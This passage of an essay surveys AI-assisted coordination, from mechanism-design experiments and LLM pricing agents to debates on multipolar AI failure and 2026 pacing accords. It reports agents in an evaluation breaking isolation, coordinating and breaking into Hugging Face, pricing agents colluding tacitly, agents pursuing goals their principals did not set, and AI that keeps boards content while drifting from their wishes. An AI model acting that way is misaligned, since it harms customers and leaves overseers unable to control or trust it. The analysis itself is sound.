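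Koster and colleagues began with records of how thousands of people had played. They trained neural networks to imitate these players and to vote between rules as people did. A learning system then tried rules on the imitation players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, used the new data to improve the imitations, and repeated the process.

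The final rule mostly rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It won 66 percent of real votes against equal division, 61 percent against division by coins given, and 54.5 percent against division by the fraction given. It had no reliable advantage over division by the fraction given when players' starting coins were most unequal.

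The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule won 62 percent of the vote against them. These former players tended to reward poor players too little for giving a large share of what they had.

When the simulated players maximized their own earnings instead of realistically imitating people, the search produced a rule that paid out mainly to the poor. In games with real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing under this rule, which left everyone worse off, and 57 percent of people preferred the original AI rule. A designer who assumes perfect rationality can therefore get a rule that fails with people, even in a simple game.

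A new rule can also change people's behaviour in ways that old records don't show. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a random rule, collects votes on it from real players, trains a better rule and repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. But the paper warns that participants may try to influence the outcome if they know that their behaviour will train the next rule. A company could ignore a mild rule during a trial in the hope of getting a weaker one.

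The search also depended on the players having to accept whatever rule was in force. The rich player could keep her coins but could not leave the game. A firm in a race can often opt out, so a rule that works well among the firms that accept it may still fail to attract others.

### Choosing what the search should maximize

Koster and colleagues' system maximized votes. The imitation players voted according to their payouts relative to the coins they started with, because this best predicted how people voted. An extra coin therefore counted five times as much in the vote of a player who started with 2 coins as in that of a player who started with 10. The poor players also had three of the four votes. The researchers acknowledge that such a system could let a majority exploit a minority, though they consider this less serious in their game, where the minority was the richest player.

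The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues developed at the software company Salesforce, used a learning system to set tax rates in a simulated economy. The system was trained to maximize total income multiplied by a measure of equality, and it shared the tax revenue equally among the simulated workers. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. While the system learned to set the rates, they learned to earn as much as they could for their effort.

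According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the system rediscovered a well-known economic theory of optimal tax rates, and the workers learned to reduce their taxes by shifting income between years. But the rates it chose exceeded 50 percent at every income level and reached 80 percent for some lower earners, which few voters would accept. The objective did not include political support. It also did not directly measure effort, so a society that worked twice as hard for the same incomes would get the same score.

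Even when the possible results are known, the best rule can depend on the objective. Suppose a search has found three rules for a group of four people, and equality is scored from 0, when one person has all the income, to 1, when everyone has the same income.

| Rule | Incomes | Total | Equality | Total × equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 4, 4, 4 | 32 | 0.50 | 16 |
| B | 9, 6, 6, 6 | 27 | 0.89 | 24 |
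| C | 2, 7, 7, 7 | 23 | 0.78 | 18 |

A gives the highest total income, and B scores highest on the AI Economist's objective. If people vote for whatever pays them most, C beats each of the others by three votes to one. Which is best depends on what the group should want, and more computing power would not settle that.

The objectives don't always conflict. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a system to maximize total returns in a game where people received resources from a shared pool and could give some back with interest. The system learned a policy that produced a large surplus and roughly equal gains. This is plausible because anyone who receives nothing in this game has nothing to give back. The researchers then worked out a simpler rule that they could explain to the players, which performed about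 as well and was more popular.

Every objective still omits something. The scores in the table would be the same if the four people earned their incomes by poisoning a river, and a more powerful search would be more likely to find rules that raise a score at the expense of something it leaves out.

### Looking for loopholes before adoption

AI could also examine rules that people have written themselves, which is the purpose of Forethought's charter tech. The main example is a "governance dynamics analyser". Given a constitution, a company charter or a draft treaty, it maps who can do what, how many votes each decision needs, who can delegate power and how people can appeal. It prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous, compares the map with a library of known failures, and may simulate the institution with some members trying to abuse it. It then reports how the rules are likely to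 work in practice, where they could fail, and how to change them without defeating the drafters' purpose.

The European Union's treaty has the kind of flaw that AI simulations might find. Before the other governments can suspend a member's voting rights for seriously violating the Union's values, they must agree unanimously that a violation has occurred. The accused government has no vote on this, but two offenders can protect each other, as Hungary promised to do for Poland in 2017. A simulation with two offenders might have revealed this problem, which a simulation with only one would probably have missed.

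Forethought presents the analyser as a sketch and reports no working version. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* says that only a handful of projects are building any AI tools for decisions and coordination. Among other first steps, Forethought suggests working with open-source software projects and other communities that often change their rules, so that researchers can compare the tool's predictions with what happens. Treaties would be a poor place to begin, because their failures are rare and may take decades to appear.

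The same tool could help someone planning a corporate takeover or a coup. Suppose a charter has ten exploitable flaws, and the drafters' tool has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one. It will find all ten only 35 percent of the time, while an attacker may need only one flaw. Forethought proposes making the technology widely available. If attackers have the same tool as the drafters, they will mostly find flaws that the drafters have already fixed. This protection weakens when a better tool comes out, so the members need a way to amend the charter, as Ostrom's villagers could amend their rules.

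Charter tech doesn't need a single score to maximize, since it can start from what the drafters say they want. But it can't determine which consequences count as failures. For example, a large country may see a veto as a dangerous obstacle, while a small country may see it as an essential protection.

### Rules for AI agents

AI agents may soon need institutions of their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) uses this case to argue that researchers should study the rules of a group of agents as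 well as each agent's behaviour.

Some of Ostrom's principles would be hard to apply to groups of AI agents. A fisherman banned from Alanya's waters can't return under a new identity, but an operator can copy or rename a banned agent, so reputation and gradually increasing penalties would have little effect. Törnberg therefore wants to hold the people or organizations that run the agents accountable, and to keep records of which model did what. He also points out that agreement among many agents is weak evidence if they run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

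AI agents make institutions easier to study in one respect, because researchers can run the same agents under different rules, which they cannot do with a country. Wyse and colleagues did this on a small scale in their contract experiment. The same models did better or worse than they had without a contract, depending on whether the contract was written in code or ordinary language.

Rules may also need to change as behaviour improves. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a system that could reward or penalize learning agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but had to pay for each intervention. It first rewarded cooperators, while they were few, then switched to punishing defectors as cooperation spread and the rewards became expensive. In a population with 90 cooperators and 10 defectors, for example, it is cheaper to punish the defectors than to reward the cooperators. This strategy greatly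 increased cooperation, although the agents and the game were simple.

Törnberg proposes larger experiments in which groups of AI research agents follow different publishing rules. He already runs MoltJournal, a non-profit experimental journal for such agents. Their operators must earn credits by reviewing other papers before they can submit their own. This requirement resembles the duties that Ostrom's villagers owed one another, and it could prevent agents from flooding the journal with papers that nobody checks. But Törnberg warns that if the credits reward the number of reviews, agents may write superficial ones or collude to approve one another's work.

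## Agreements that harm people outside them

The tools described so far help parties reach and keep the agreements they want, but people outside an agreement may be better off if the parties keep competing. If two bakeries agree to stop undercutting each other, for example, their customers pay more.

The two-firm game can represent both kinds of race. The firms earn the same amounts as before, and the table adds the effects on their customers, first for an agreement to test products properly and then for an agreement to keep prices high.

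| | Firms' combined earnings | Customers' gain if the agreement is about testing | Customers' gain if it is about prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms keep it | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| One firm breaks it | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Both firms break it | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Keeping the testing agreement raises the total for firms and customers from 4 to 14, while keeping the price agreement lowers it from 10 to 8. Under the price agreement, customers lose 6 and firms gain only 4. The difference of 2 is a net loss, because some customers who would have paid more than the product costs to make now go without it.

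The firms' own earnings are the same in the two cases, the agreement to test products and the cartel. A delegate that considers only those earnings will recommend both agreements equally, and the same deposits, penalties and monitors can enforce either one. If catching 6 percent of cheating each month is enough to keep patient firms to a promise to test their products, it is also enough to sustain a patient cartel.

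In Coase's terms, the customers could pay the firms 5 to compete, and both sides would be better off. But thousands of customers would have the same free-rider problem as the factory's neighbours, and the payment would give other firms a reason to threaten to form cartels.

### AI agents that keep prices high

Firms that fix prices usually have to discuss it, which leaves evidence, but AI pricing agents may not need to communicate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, a model received its firm's costs, both firms' recent prices, and its own firm's recent sales and profits, then chose a price and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed the models in everyday language to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate,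 and gave them no way to message each other.

Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. Under the experiment's demand formula, raising the price from 1.47 to 1.92 adds about 23 to the firms' combined profit per round and costs their customers about 39.

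In the main experiment, which used GPT-4, prices ended up above the competitive level under two sets of instructions. One set included the point that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales, and prices averaged 1.69. The other instead repeated that profit was important, and prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level. When Fish and her colleagues gave the second set to the much newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

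Agents rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, but when they did, they nearly always advised avoiding one. To test whether such advice affected prices, the researchers rewound the experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then charged more. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. A similar threat of retaliation keeps the two firms careful when they meet every month. In theory, telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones should have made retaliation less of a deterrent, but the average price barely changed.

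A shopkeeper could therefore take part in something like a cartel without meaning to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors, its answer was no. They also mention an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models that could communicate did so to collude.

Later work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how sellers set up their agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional pricing algorithms ended up charging close to cost in that market, as did language models that received only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds. In a market more like the one Fish and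 colleagues studied, the two individual changes with the largest effects were hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history, although results varied widely between runs.

High prices also depend on rivals keeping their own prices high. One conventional algorithm priced just below a language model's high price and took 71 percent of the profits, and after about 200 rounds the language model stopped charging the high price. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), differences between agents can weaken collusion, though a difference in model size is not enough. Telling the agents not to collude also lowered prices, but sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to add that instruction.

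These simulated markets show that good monitoring can be harmful. Agents that can see each other's prices can punish a price cut at once, and it would be hard to hide prices from them, because an agent can read any price that a customer can. The markets are simple, without new competitors or large buyers who can negotiate, so they do not show how much AI agents raise prices in real shops.

### Can designers favour defence?

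Forethought's researchers worry that AI-assisted coordination could help people fix prices, run crime rings, and plot coups, and could help AI companies collude against the rest of society. They add that automated enforcement could make people more selfish, since traders who rely on escrow have less need to be known as decent.

Forethought proposes building "defense-favoured" coordination technology, which would help people protect themselves more than it helps them harm others. Forethought argues that the benefits are very large and include helping the public coordinate against these abuses. It also expects somebody to build the tools anyway, so careful people who start early can influence which versions spread. That second argument resembles the reasoning that keeps AI companies racing, since each can say that a less careful rival would otherwise take its place. Forethought says it does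 not yet know which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis of the question.

There is a good argument that cheaper coordination favours the public. If organizing costs $5 a head, five firms can form a cartel for $25, while their 10,000 customers need $50,000 to oppose it. Cutting the cost to 5 cents a head saves the firms about $25 and the customers $49,500. Small groups with a clear common interest can already organize, so large groups have more to gain. The argument assumes that both groups can use the tools, but Forethought warns that wealthy users could get them first if computing is expensive.

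Tools that keep secrets are harder to defend. Suppose a general needs ten officers for a coup, and each officer he approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting him. The chance that nobody does is only 35 percent. Forethought describes a networking tool that would privately record what people want and introduce those with matching aims. If it revealed names only after ten officers had signed up, the general would not have to approach anyone. An informer could still sign up, but the plot would be less likely to be exposed. The same tool would help ten employees who have each noticed a fraud and are afraid to report it alone, but nothing in its design would let it help them without also helping the officers.

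A more promising rule would let parties hide their evidence but make them publish their terms. Two countries can publish an arms treaty and still keep their inspectors' findings secret, whereas a cartel or a coup plot would fail if published. But the rule would also expose the employees, and dissidents planning a protest under a dictatorship. It would miss the pricing agents, which have no written terms to publish, and anyone with a copy of the software could ignore the rule. So it works better as a condition for using a particular service, such as a public arbitrator, than as a way of deciding which tools to invent.

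Some coordination may serve none of the people involved. AI agents have already worked together toward goals their principals did not set, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports findings from an August 2026 inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

### Competition law and agreements to slow down

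Antitrust law already provides a blunt defence against harmful agreements between companies. American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output "per se", meaning without considering the companies' reasons.

A court might refuse to consider companies' claims that their agreements protect the public, because a judge who is usually right could still approve mostly harmful ones. Suppose competitors make 100 agreements to limit output. The companies claim that all of them protect the public, but only five do. A judge who can tell the difference 80 percent of the time will approve four of the five good agreements and 19 of the 95 bad ones, so 19 of the 23 she approves will be harmful.

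An agreement between AI companies to slow down is also an agreement to limit output. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court might condemn such a pause per se, without considering the companies' reasons. A court that did consider those reasons might still reject them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety.

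Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until researchers had dealt with the danger. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because it has not agreed to anything, but its rivals can carry on. A binding agreement carries the greatest legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

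The promises, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause work would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. AI tools for commitment and verification would therefore make a pause more reliable and the case against it easier to prove. A company might win in the end, but Felstead points out that it could face years of lawsuits and have to pay three times the damages if it lost.

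The objection has now come up in practice. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress.

Several current and former officials nevertheless see no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Officials and companies may partly be discussing different things. Government guidance from 2014 supports sharing technical information about cyber threats but does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing legal protections cover such agreements only in part.

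Others suspect the companies' motives. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that people should be deeply suspicious of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations, because the regulations could keep out competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules.

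Their suspicion is reasonable even if the danger is real. A pause could protect the public from a dangerous system while saving the leading companies money and preserving their lead. Like the firms in the table, which would sign both agreements, the companies might sign whichever effect is larger, so their willingness to sign is little evidence of which one is.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and legislators answer to people outside the deal. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. In the meantime, he wants the government to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause, and to set conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

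Antitrust law could block an open agreement to pause, yet it may not reach AI agents that keep prices high without an agreement. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two American appeals courts have asked whether a pricing algorithm combines competitors' private data. If it uses each client's data separately, the antitrust claim fails. The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues used only their own firm's results and publicly visible prices. European regulators don't have to prove a formal agreement, but they still need to show a concerted practice or an exchange of information. That might be hard to show if two agents had only watched each other's prices.

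### People with no delegate

A law gives voters some say over an agreement, but many of the people the agreement affects cannot vote on it, including foreigners, children and people not yet born. Felstead notes that the risks of advanced AI fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. AI delegates could bring some of these people into a negotiation, although people not yet born cannot appoint one. Those who were represented would still bargain with whatever rights and wealth they started with.

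Suppose two countries share a fishing ground. They would earn an extra 20 between them by emptying it now, but people fifty years later would lose 100. Those people would pay the countries to leave the fish alone, but they don't exist yet. Someone acting for them could borrow 20, pay the countries, and pass on the debt. At 2 percent interest, the debt would grow to about 54 in fifty years, so the future people would be 46 better off. At 4 percent, it would grow to 142, so the future people would be better off without the deal.

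A representative with the power to borrow on behalf of future generations could help them or ruin them, and they could not dismiss it. Existing representatives have much weaker powers. For example, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations, but cannot veto those decisions. AI might let such an office follow thousands of negotiations instead of a few.

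A delegate for future people would still have to guess what they will want. An ordinary delegate can learn from its principal's complaints, but this one would receive none until the agreement had already affected the people it represents. Its instructions would have to come from people alive today, some of whom would gain from the deals it was supposed to question. The problem is most serious for a permanent settlement between great powers, because today's leaders could divide everything between themselves and leave later generations no way to reopen the bargain.

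## Whether AI that serves its own user would escape the trap

Suppose every party in a race had an AI delegate that did what its principal wanted. Two such delegates would still cut corners if they played the two-firm game once and could not bargain. But capable delegates might foresee the trap, explain it to their principals and arrange a way out. Researchers have argued about whether they would since 2021, when the debate began with a story by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

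### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a set of stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies buy AI management assistants, and some go on to automate management entirely. The most automated companies close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively. They trade more and more with one another in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

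The boards of directors still exist but can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs, and its facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The companies keep expanding and gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

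Paul Christiano asked why any of these companies would put production ahead of its shareholders if its AI was aligned with them. An aligned company would also automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity. Christiano also wondered why no AI chief executive in the story tells its board where things are heading. He concluded that the AI systems in the story must already be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

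Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agreed. She accepted that AI systems serving different people could do badly as a group, and that someone might have to design them to cooperate. But she argued that people who already had AI that did what they asked could ask it to design cooperative systems. She added that an uncooperative AI would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same.

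The programs that are careful only towards identical programs show what she may have had in mind. A firm that adopts one earns 3 instead of 1 if its rival has adopted it too, and loses nothing if the rival always cuts corners, so adopting it can only help, however unlikely the rival is to follow. But if the firm had to spend 0.2 on making its AI simple enough for a rival to read, adoption would be worthwhile only if the rival had more than a 10 percent chance of doing the same. Nobody knows the real cost, because nobody can yet make an advanced AI readable in this way.

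### What it costs to look after people

Critch thought that organizations whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to beat organizations that also want other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that they would win very slowly. He imagined an economy in which the average party saves 99 percent of its income and one person saves 95 percent. He estimated that her share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, she loses less than that, because her wealth grows about 6,900-fold and she keeps 69 percent of her original share. A rich economy could keep people safe and comfortable for a small part of its income, so competition would take a very long time to displace them.

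Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worried about the early years, when a company might gain a lot by taking people out of its decisions. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one stops consulting its directors and grows by 2 percent a month. If consulting directors holds the other company's growth to 1 percent, it will have 36 percent of their combined business after five years. If consulting them slows its growth only to 1.95 percent, it will have 49 percent. Critch feared something like the first case and Christiano expected something like the second, but neither had data on how much human oversight would slow an automated company.

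### Is an AI aligned if its board is content?

In Critch's scenario, an AI chief executive at first meets regularly with its board, which corrects its course. The directors find that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell the AI to act without them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to such an agreement, years before AI developers faced the same problem over a pause.

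Christiano thought this AI was a textbook case of misalignment. It keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner wants, which is what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. He compared it to a person who isn't acting on your behalf because you have to check on him every day to stop him from taking your things and refusing to give them back when you ask.

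Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is dangerous to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If each decision preserves 99.99 percent of what the board cares about, 10,000 decisions preserve 37 percent of it and a million preserve almost nothing. This assumes that the losses build up and nobody repairs them, and the boards gave up the meetings that were meant to repair them.

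Christiano and Critch mainly disagree about whether an AI that keeps its board locally content is aligned. Christiano says it isn't, so he thinks solving alignment would remove the problem. Critch thinks such an AI is aligned enough for the board to keep using it, and that companies already have every reason to build AI that meets that standard. He therefore wanted additional researchers to work on bargaining between companies and countries, though he did not want existing alignment researchers to stop their work.

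Much depends on what the directors know. Suppose the AI tells them accurately that they will lose control of the company within ten years, and they continue because a rival would otherwise ruin them within two. The AI has served them well, and only an agreement with the rival would help. If the AI hides the danger or fails to notice it, the directors need a better AI. Critch's story has elements of both cases. His AI warns the board that it will follow their wishes less closely, but later the directors cannot find out whether their company still serves anyone, which an AI that did what they wanted would surely tell them.

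Another participant in the discussion suggested that the difficulty of the meetings matters too. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but if correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better. That effort could also grow as the AI became more capable, and then even directors who wanted to keep control would find it harder each year.

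### Would truthful advisers stop the great powers?

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that faithful AI would prevent the disaster even if companies could not agree among themselves. If governments' AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, they would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was likely to die. Governments can regulate companies, and they have invaded small countries over threats much less serious than human extinction.

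Shulman also thought that only a few leaders had to act. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, China more than $14 trillion, and the world more than $130 trillion. The same countries had an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. A few governments could therefore force a slowdown and still stay ahead of everyone smaller. Shulman pointed out that these governments had also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He expected them to be as cautious with AI, unlike with climate change, where the harm is slower and more widely spread. He added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before the great powers could stop them.

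Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century. He thought it might develop too gradually to cause alarm. In his example, a group within one country favours efficiency over everything else and makes that country slightly more productive. A rival country copies the group's methods to keep up. Each step is too small for the leaders to meet about, and by the time the steps add up to a large change, the group has more power than the leaders do. A truthful AI adviser would help here only if it forecast the eventual result of many small steps and the leaders acted on the forecast before any harm was visible.

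Another critic described a war that begins even though every AI involved is trying to help its own side. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that have done well in other fields but are poor at bargaining. The systems recommend automatic threats that they honestly judge to be safe, but the threats from different sides conflict and set off the war. Shulman doubted that an AI powerful enough to run a war would be so bad at predicting one, and thought it ought to give its leaders a realistic estimate of the danger. The critic replied that leaders in a hurry might not test an AI on this skill, and that governments have trusted overconfident generals before. Shulman's argument therefore needs AI that is both honest and good at forecasting conflict, and a government could have an honest AI that forecasts badly.

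Shulman thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned AI to advise them, though he considered this unlikely. He also thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between people still developing the technology.

### Representatives for everyone

The argument resumed in 2025 over *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues. They argued that people could lose control of their civilization without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them.

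Critics raised the same objection that Kosoy and Christiano had raised with Critch, that an AI truly aligned with someone would help that person avoid the trap. Duvenaud called it a good objection and agreed that solving alignment might be enough. But competition takes place on many levels at once, and he thought the main question was how difficult coordination would be. People might be fine if it was easy, but if it was hard, they might fall into the trap even though they saw it coming.

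Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, answered that people might not need to coordinate. They already own capital and have some influence, and powerful AI would make excellent representation very cheap. A person's AI could invest and seek influence the same way any rival's AI would, then let that person decide how to use what it gained. People who saved enough would therefore keep about the share they started with. Christiano had earlier named this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, meaning that any strategy that works for a ruthless competitor is also available to the AI of someone with better aims.

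A defender of the paper imagined two groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, he expected A to win, but its members to have lost control. Greenblatt replied that B's AI could copy A's methods while using a tiny fraction of B's resources to keep its people alive. Feeding everyone on Earth takes about 1 percent of the world's income. Greenblatt thought B would have nearly an even chance if alignment was solved.

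He also worked out what would happen if alignment wasn't solved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three, and B spends one month making its AI safe. B then has a one in three chance of finishing first, because its lead must be more than a month. If the month of work succeeds half the time, B wins safely in one case out of six, compared with one in two if its AI had been safe without extra work.

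Greenblatt regarded this as a one-time burden for B. If B had to bear it for every new generation of AI, the result would be much worse. With a one-in-three chance of staying ahead each time, B would survive three independent rounds only about 4 percent of the time, even if the safety work always succeeded. Both sides recognized the importance of whether the burden would recur. Greenblatt expected that an AI aligned well enough would align its successors. His critic expected safety to remain a burden, partly because proving that a system is safe may take a lot of resources even when it is.

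Greenblatt defended the claim that some people would keep control, which is much weaker than the claim that races would end well. He thought it plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during the transition, even without misaligned AI. He also expected that nearly everyone might soon be out of work. Strategy-stealing preserves a person's share of capital, but most people live on wages. If someone who earns $50,000 a year and has $10,000 in savings loses her job to AI while the economy grows tenfold, a perfect representative might turn her savings into $100,000. At a 5 percent return, that gives her $5,000 a year.

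The two sides also disagreed about whom the AI would serve. Greenblatt thought directors and politicians would be too shrewd to put an AI in charge of an organization and align it with the organization's mission instead of with themselves. He expected that if they were about to lose power, they would ask an AI for advice and change course. His critics thought leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. One critic imagined a citizen whose AI tells her that keeping any influence would take a massive reform of the government, but that it isn't allowed to help with anything so disruptive.

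The history of the British monarchy supports Kulveit and his colleagues, though this is disputed. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the money is spent. An opponent pointed out that kings noticed they were losing power and that the process was violent. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his power and was beheaded. If leaders resist as hard as he did, disempowerment would not be gradual, and a truthful AI adviser would give them earlier warning than Charles had.

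### Getting everyone to join

The representatives in this debate can advise and invest, but an agreement also needs members. Getting companies to join is a separate problem from getting them to comply, because a monitor and a large deposit can stop a member from cheating but cannot constrain a company that never signed.

Suppose ten companies can each take a precaution that costs 3.5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them take it, each is better off by 6.5. A company that acted alone would lose 2.5, so none does. An agreement among four gives each member 0.5, while the six outsiders get 4 each without paying anything. A fifth company would receive 1.5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it stays out. None of the four will leave, because an agreement among three would lose money and collapse. The ten companies therefore gain 26 in total, instead of the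 65 they would gain if all of them took the precaution.

Everyone in this example is honest, and compliance is perfect. Better delegates would help each company understand that it should let others join first. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett found the same pattern in models of environmental treaties. In those models, many countries would sign a self-enforcing treaty only when it achieved little more than they would have achieved separately.

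A penalty on companies that stay out could solve this. A company that joins always loses 3.5 and gains 1, so a penalty of more than 2.5 would bring in all ten. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, uses this kind of penalty by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Such penalties require someone who can punish parties that never agreed to the rules. In an AI race, that could be a government with power over its companies, or a group of countries that controls the supply of chips. Shulman's great powers could punish anyone else, but not each other.

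Another way is to have the agreement take effect only when everyone has signed, which gives each party a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, even though its worldwide network of sensors has been detecting nuclear tests for years.

The test-ban treaty also shows that institutions can change much more slowly than tools. A company could replace its negotiating software overnight, but a legislature still has to pass a law, and a treaty's members still have to ratify it. Faster tools may even widen the gap. If AI can reach a decision in seconds and a board needs a week to discuss it, that week becomes a greater relative disadvantage each time the AI improves. AI could draft a treaty and answer legislators' questions, but legislators who needed time to be persuaded, or who hoped to gain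 by waiting, would still delay it.

### The developers' own race in 2026

AI developers provided a partial test of these arguments in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. The statement describes a race to the bottom almost exactly. It says that progress might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

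The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not promise to slow down, and the statement doesn't bind their employers. Schulman said he had signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. That has some value, since a company is more likely to propose a deal if it knows its rivals' staff want one too. But people throughout the industry could want a slower race and still keep racing, like the boards in Critch's story.

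In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match that commitment. Hosting evaluators does not itself slow development, although the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats these pledges as commitments in a proposed slowdown. Hosting them was also the only step a company could take alone without giving up its position. The other two steps, which would have changed the race, needed other parties and remained proposals.

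Later that month, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and a committee of independent directors are then to check the company's work.

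The companies can choose their own auditors and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single way of testing, although the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". None of the four kinds of control limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could comply with all of them and still race.

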